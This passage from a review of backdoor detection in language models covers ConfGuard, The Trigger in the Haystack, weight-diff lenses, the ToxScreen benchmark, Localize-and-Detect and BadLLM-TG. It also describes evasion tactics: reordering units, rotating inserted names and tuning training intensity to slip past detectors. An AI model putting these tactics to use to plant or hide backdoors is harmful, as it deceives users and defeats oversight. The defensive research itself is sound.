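Other internal signals are easy to find once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers used the known triggers to choose them, which a defender who has never seen the trigger can't do.

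### Watching for abnormal confidence

Finetuning often teaches a backdoored model to produce one fixed sentence. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a training set of 10,000 examples with a 10% poison rate. After three passes, the model has trained on the target sentence 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. When it writes the target sentence, it then tends to put nearly all the probability on one token at every step, whereas ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible.

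ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and stops the output when the count exceeds ten. It needs only the probability of the most likely token, not the model's weights or a clean model. Even a paying API customer could use it if the provider reveals those probabilities. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it caught nearly all triggered inputs in most cases and flagged few clean ones.

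ConfGuard works only if the target is long and fixed. It would probably miss AutoBackdoor's recommendations, because a restaurant's name takes only a few tokens. It would probably also miss a backdoor that writes different flawed code each time. Fifty poisoned examples seen once would produce much weaker memorisation than 3,000 repetitions. ConfGuard could also interrupt a harmless answer that quotes a memorised text, such as a software licence.

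### Making a model reveal its poison

Memorisation can also expose a backdoor before anyone uses it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no clean reference, training data or knowledge of the target behaviour. It works in four steps:

- *Leak*: The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and samples 510 continuations with different settings. The model often reproduces examples from its finetuning data.
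- *Find repetitions*: It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur within the largest group.
- *Score*: It puts each candidate string before ordinary prompts and measures how the model's attention and output change.
- *Test*: It compares the model's answers with and without the best candidates.

The scoring step checks whether a candidate trigger changes the output, makes it more predictable, and receives little attention from the prompt's tokens. The last sign is almost the reverse of the one AttenTD looks for, so a detector designed for classifiers may look for the wrong pattern in a chatbot.

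The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one backdoored model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied in how much of the trigger it took to activate the backdoor.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models and found working triggers for most models backdoored to produce insecure code. The clean sample is small enough that even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

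Later tests were less favourable. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. In both, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the idea that models leak their poisoned training data, using a backdoor activated by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A fixed string is easier to recover this way because it recurs exactly.

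### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

A buyer often knows which public model a seller finetuned. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare the two. For each layer, their main method subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits the difference into parts:

*ΔW = W(new) − W(old) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Each part describes a change in the layer's behaviour. When activity inside the layer matches the pattern *v*, the layer adds the direction *u* to its output, with strength *σ*. A tool called a *lens* estimates which words each direction would make more likely in the final output. If finetuning planted a backdoor that makes the model mention whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the lens's list of words.

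Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, one of them with two training methods. They also trained a version of each that penalised the telltale words on ordinary prompts. Their best weight-based method ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word among about 72,600 words:

| Version of the whale backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing internal activity | Comparing output probabilities |
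|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Telltale words penalised on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only weights that read a layer's input trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering a model's internal units, along with their connected weights, leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes a direct subtraction of weights meaningless. The other methods still work because they compare behaviour or activity. A defender should therefore use more than one kind of comparison, although an attacker could presumably combine tricks too.

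A word can rank high even when a model has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so the method had detected that the finetuning involved refusals. Similarly, "whale" would probably rank at the top for a model finetuned to discuss whales, even without a backdoor.

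The ranks also make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the finetuning data. In a realistic attack, much more finetuning on clean data could hide the backdoor's effect on the weights.

Some methods need a clean model even when their names suggest otherwise. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) call their method "knowledge-free", and the defender needs no information about the trigger. But the method checks whether the suspect model is closer than a clean model to learning a new, artificial backdoor. The theory is that an existing backdoor makes a second easier to plant.

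The main methods require the following:

| Method | What it can identify | Access | Reference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on a classifier | Backdoored model, trigger | Weights | Clean labelled texts |
| AttenTD | Backdoored model | Attention values | Ordinary texts |
| TABDet | Backdoored model | Label scores | Many models known to be clean or backdoored |
| ConfGuard | Triggered input | Probability of the top token | None |
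| The Trigger in the Haystack | Backdoored model, trigger | Model files | None |
| Weight comparison | What finetuning changed | Weights of both models | The original model |
| Localize-and-Detect | Backdoored model, affected task | Output probabilities and answers from both models | The original model and a list of tasks |

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. In this benchmark, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues finetuned six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and most of the backdoored models used 10%.

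The triggers were a single common token, a phrase stating the year, a group of names for one politician, a youthful slang style, and any discussion of a particular person. The backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests, give negative answers, label harmful prompts as safe, or criticise that person.

In 6 of the 24 combinations of model and objective, even the most successful version of the backdoor worked on at most 40% of triggered inputs. If a detector misses one of these backdoors, it may be because the backdoor is too weak to find.

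Hughes and colleagues tested four ways to recover a trigger. The simplest, a token look-up, tries the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts, then ranks them by attack success rate. The other three use gradients to search for effective strings. One, GCG, repeatedly changes tokens in a five-token string to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Another also tries to weaken the model's internal signal for refusal.

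None of the gradient searches recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found *jailbreaks*, strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

These figures overstate what a defender could achieve, because Hughes and colleagues always included the real trigger among the candidates and put it in the position used during training. A defender could test every token individually, but 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require about 86 billion answers.

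Tokens other than the real trigger can also produce its effect, which makes the real one harder to identify. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the real trigger unlocked harmful answers 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. For one Qwen classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so ranking first was weak evidence that a token was the real trigger. ToxScreen scores the recovery of triggers, not how often a detector wrongly flags a clean model.

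To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the weights interact to produce the unwanted behaviour's internal signal. For refusal, let *B* be the strength of the refusal signal, *θ* the weights and *x* the input. The measure *σ₁* is the largest effect in the matrix of mixed second derivatives, *∂²B/∂θ∂x*. For each candidate *c*, they calculate

*ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it*

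A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should lower this ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the effective false triggers and retained nearly all the planted ones. However, the paper's method section gives the cut-off as 0.70, so the cut-off needs testing on new models.

The filter may be less useful for triggers based on meaning. When the planted trigger was a group of names for one politician, the names of two other politicians also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, and lowered the ratio. This would help a defender discover the backdoor but make the original trigger harder to identify.

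Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 percentage points. They measured the change against a clean model with otherwise similar finetuning, but under their threat model, the defender doesn't have such a model.

### When a task is the trigger

Sun and colleagues' method, Localize-and-Detect, targets attacks that make a model insert biased content whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing poetry. It compares a finetuned model with the original on a list of 141 tasks and selects the three where their next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples answers from both models. If a word or phrase occurs in at least 60% of the finetuned model's answers to a task but never in the original's, the method reports poisoning.

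For the main tests, Sun and colleagues trained 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. They trained each model on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poison inserted a name, animal, place or year as a fixed word, as part of a fixed sentence or as a changing member of a category. The method identified the affected task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs.

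Many of the missed attacks were weak. Only 53 of the Llama attacks inserted the chosen content in at least 60% of answers, and the method found the right task in 45 of those 53. But the detector uses the same 60% threshold, which partly explains why attack success and detection match so closely. Attacks below the threshold could still be useful to an attacker, such as a seller whose product the model recommends in half of its answers.

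The method's accuracy depends on the initial selection of tasks. When Sun and colleagues skipped this step and checked the answers for all 141 tasks, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. When they removed the poisoned task from the list, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Rewording the test prompts so that they no longer resembled the poisoned examples reduced correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker.

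Harmless finetuning can also hide the poisoned task. In a test with 12 models, the method correctly identified 8 when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100. Checking the top ten tasks instead of the top three brought the number back to 8, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much compute.

An attacker can also vary the inserted words. One attack rotated five names for the same target so that no single name appeared often enough to set off the detector, although together they exceeded 60%. Grouping words by meaning might catch this but could also produce more false alarms.

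False alarms matter because poisoned models may be rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 downloaded models are poisoned. At the rates from the Llama tests and the 30 clean models, the method would flag about 5 of the poisoned models and about 33 clean ones, so only one flagged model in seven would be poisoned. A flag is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but it doesn't justify accusing a supplier.

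Sun and colleagues also ran the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* on 18 models with poisoned tasks. It recovered fragments of the biased content from all of them but flagged none, because there was no trigger string to reconstruct.

### Using a generator to remove a backdoor

A generator that learns from rewards can also help a defender. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to imitate an unknown trigger, then uses the imitation to weaken the backdoor. Unlike the methods above, it needs the poisoned training data, but the defender doesn't have to know which examples are poisoned.

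The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data and measures how much its confidence on each example varies early in training. Zhang and colleagues assume that confidence varies most on poisoned examples. The defender therefore takes the 5% of examples with the largest variation and treats the most common label among them as the attacker's target.

The generator then takes examples with that label as input and outputs a pattern that might be the trigger. It adds the pattern to texts with other labels, and the backdoored classifier scores the results. The generator's reward rises as the classifier becomes more confident in the target label. Zhang and colleagues change the generator's instructions between attempts but leave its weights unchanged.

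In one example, the generator identified an abbreviation as the suspected trigger. Adding it to a film review raised the classifier's confidence in the target label from 0.4% to 99.7%. Finally, the defender uses the generator to add the suspected trigger to every training text, keeps the labels unchanged, and retrains the classifier on both the original and modified texts. Like REACT's antidote examples, the modified texts weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, but with REACT the defender must specify the attack's style.

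Across three datasets and four attacks on BERT, BadLLM-TG reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. The next-best defence reduced it to 28.0%. BadLLM-TG's reduction is 79 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 76.2%. Average accuracy on clean text dropped from 91.9% to 88.6%. It dropped much further for a sentence-structure trigger in film reviews, from 90.6% to 70.3%.

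When the trigger was a sentence inserted into film reviews, the attack's success rate fell to 0.9%. A clean classifier would normally make more mistakes than that, so retraining may have turned the sentence into evidence for the opposite label. An attacker who knew about the defence might be able to exploit this.

The method depends heavily on identifying the target label. In one set of tests, removing this step raised the success rate of a biblical-style attack from 11% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues used poison rates between 10% and 40%, which give the method plenty of poisoned examples to find. With a poison rate of 0.1%, at most one in 50 of the examples in the top 5% could be poisoned, so clean examples would probably determine which label the method identified. There is also no obvious equivalent of a target label for a chatbot that writes varied answers.

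### Are the test backdoors too easy to find?

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they planted themselves, and they tend to choose training settings that make the backdoors work reliably. An attacker might instead choose settings that make a backdoor hard to find. Yan and colleagues tested whether the choice of settings affects detection.

One evaluation began with 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. It tested three detectors: two trigger-search methods and a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models. They caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and passed between 83% and 100% of the clean ones.

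Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa with three levels of training. *Moderate* training used a 3% poison rate and stopped when the attack success rate reached 70%. *Conservative* training used less poison and smaller weight updates, and stopped at the same point. *Aggressive* training used larger updates and continued for 200 passes through the data. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, and in one case detection fell from 100% to 0%.

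Conservative training weakens the real trigger's effect, so a trigger search that finds it may not identify it as the trigger. After aggressive training, only strings very close to the real trigger have much effect, and gradients no longer guide the search towards it. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the examples used to train the third detector.

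The 2026 benchmarks address only part of this objection. ToxScreen covers more models, objectives and triggers, but most of its models have a 10% poison rate and all use the same learning rate. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide some backdoors by training the models to behave like the originals on clean inputs. Backdoors that made answers negative often survived this training, but those that made models comply with harmful requests usually failed. The experiment measured only whether the backdoors still worked, so it doesn't show whether they escaped detection.

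Sun and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, varying the poison count, model size, training method and learning rate, and included some designed to evade their detector. In one set of tests, they trained all the weights in 72 models to insert names. Only 16 of these attacks succeeded, all with the higher learning rate, and the detector correctly identified 15 of them. But the defender still had the original model and a task list that included the attacker's target.

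Petrowitsch and colleagues went further in testing specific ways to hide a backdoor. They used control models and found false detections that an ordinary comparison would have counted as successes. But they tested only one model size, with one training run for each backdoor and a large share of poisoned data.

A stronger test would have one group plant the backdoors and another try to find them. The first group could vary the amount of training, hide known warning signs and use poisoned sets selected for strength. It would mix the backdoored models with clean ones that had learned similar content, and keep secret which were which until the second group had given its verdicts. The test would still cover only the attacks its designers thought of, and Petrowitsch and colleagues note that some backdoors can in principle be undetectable.
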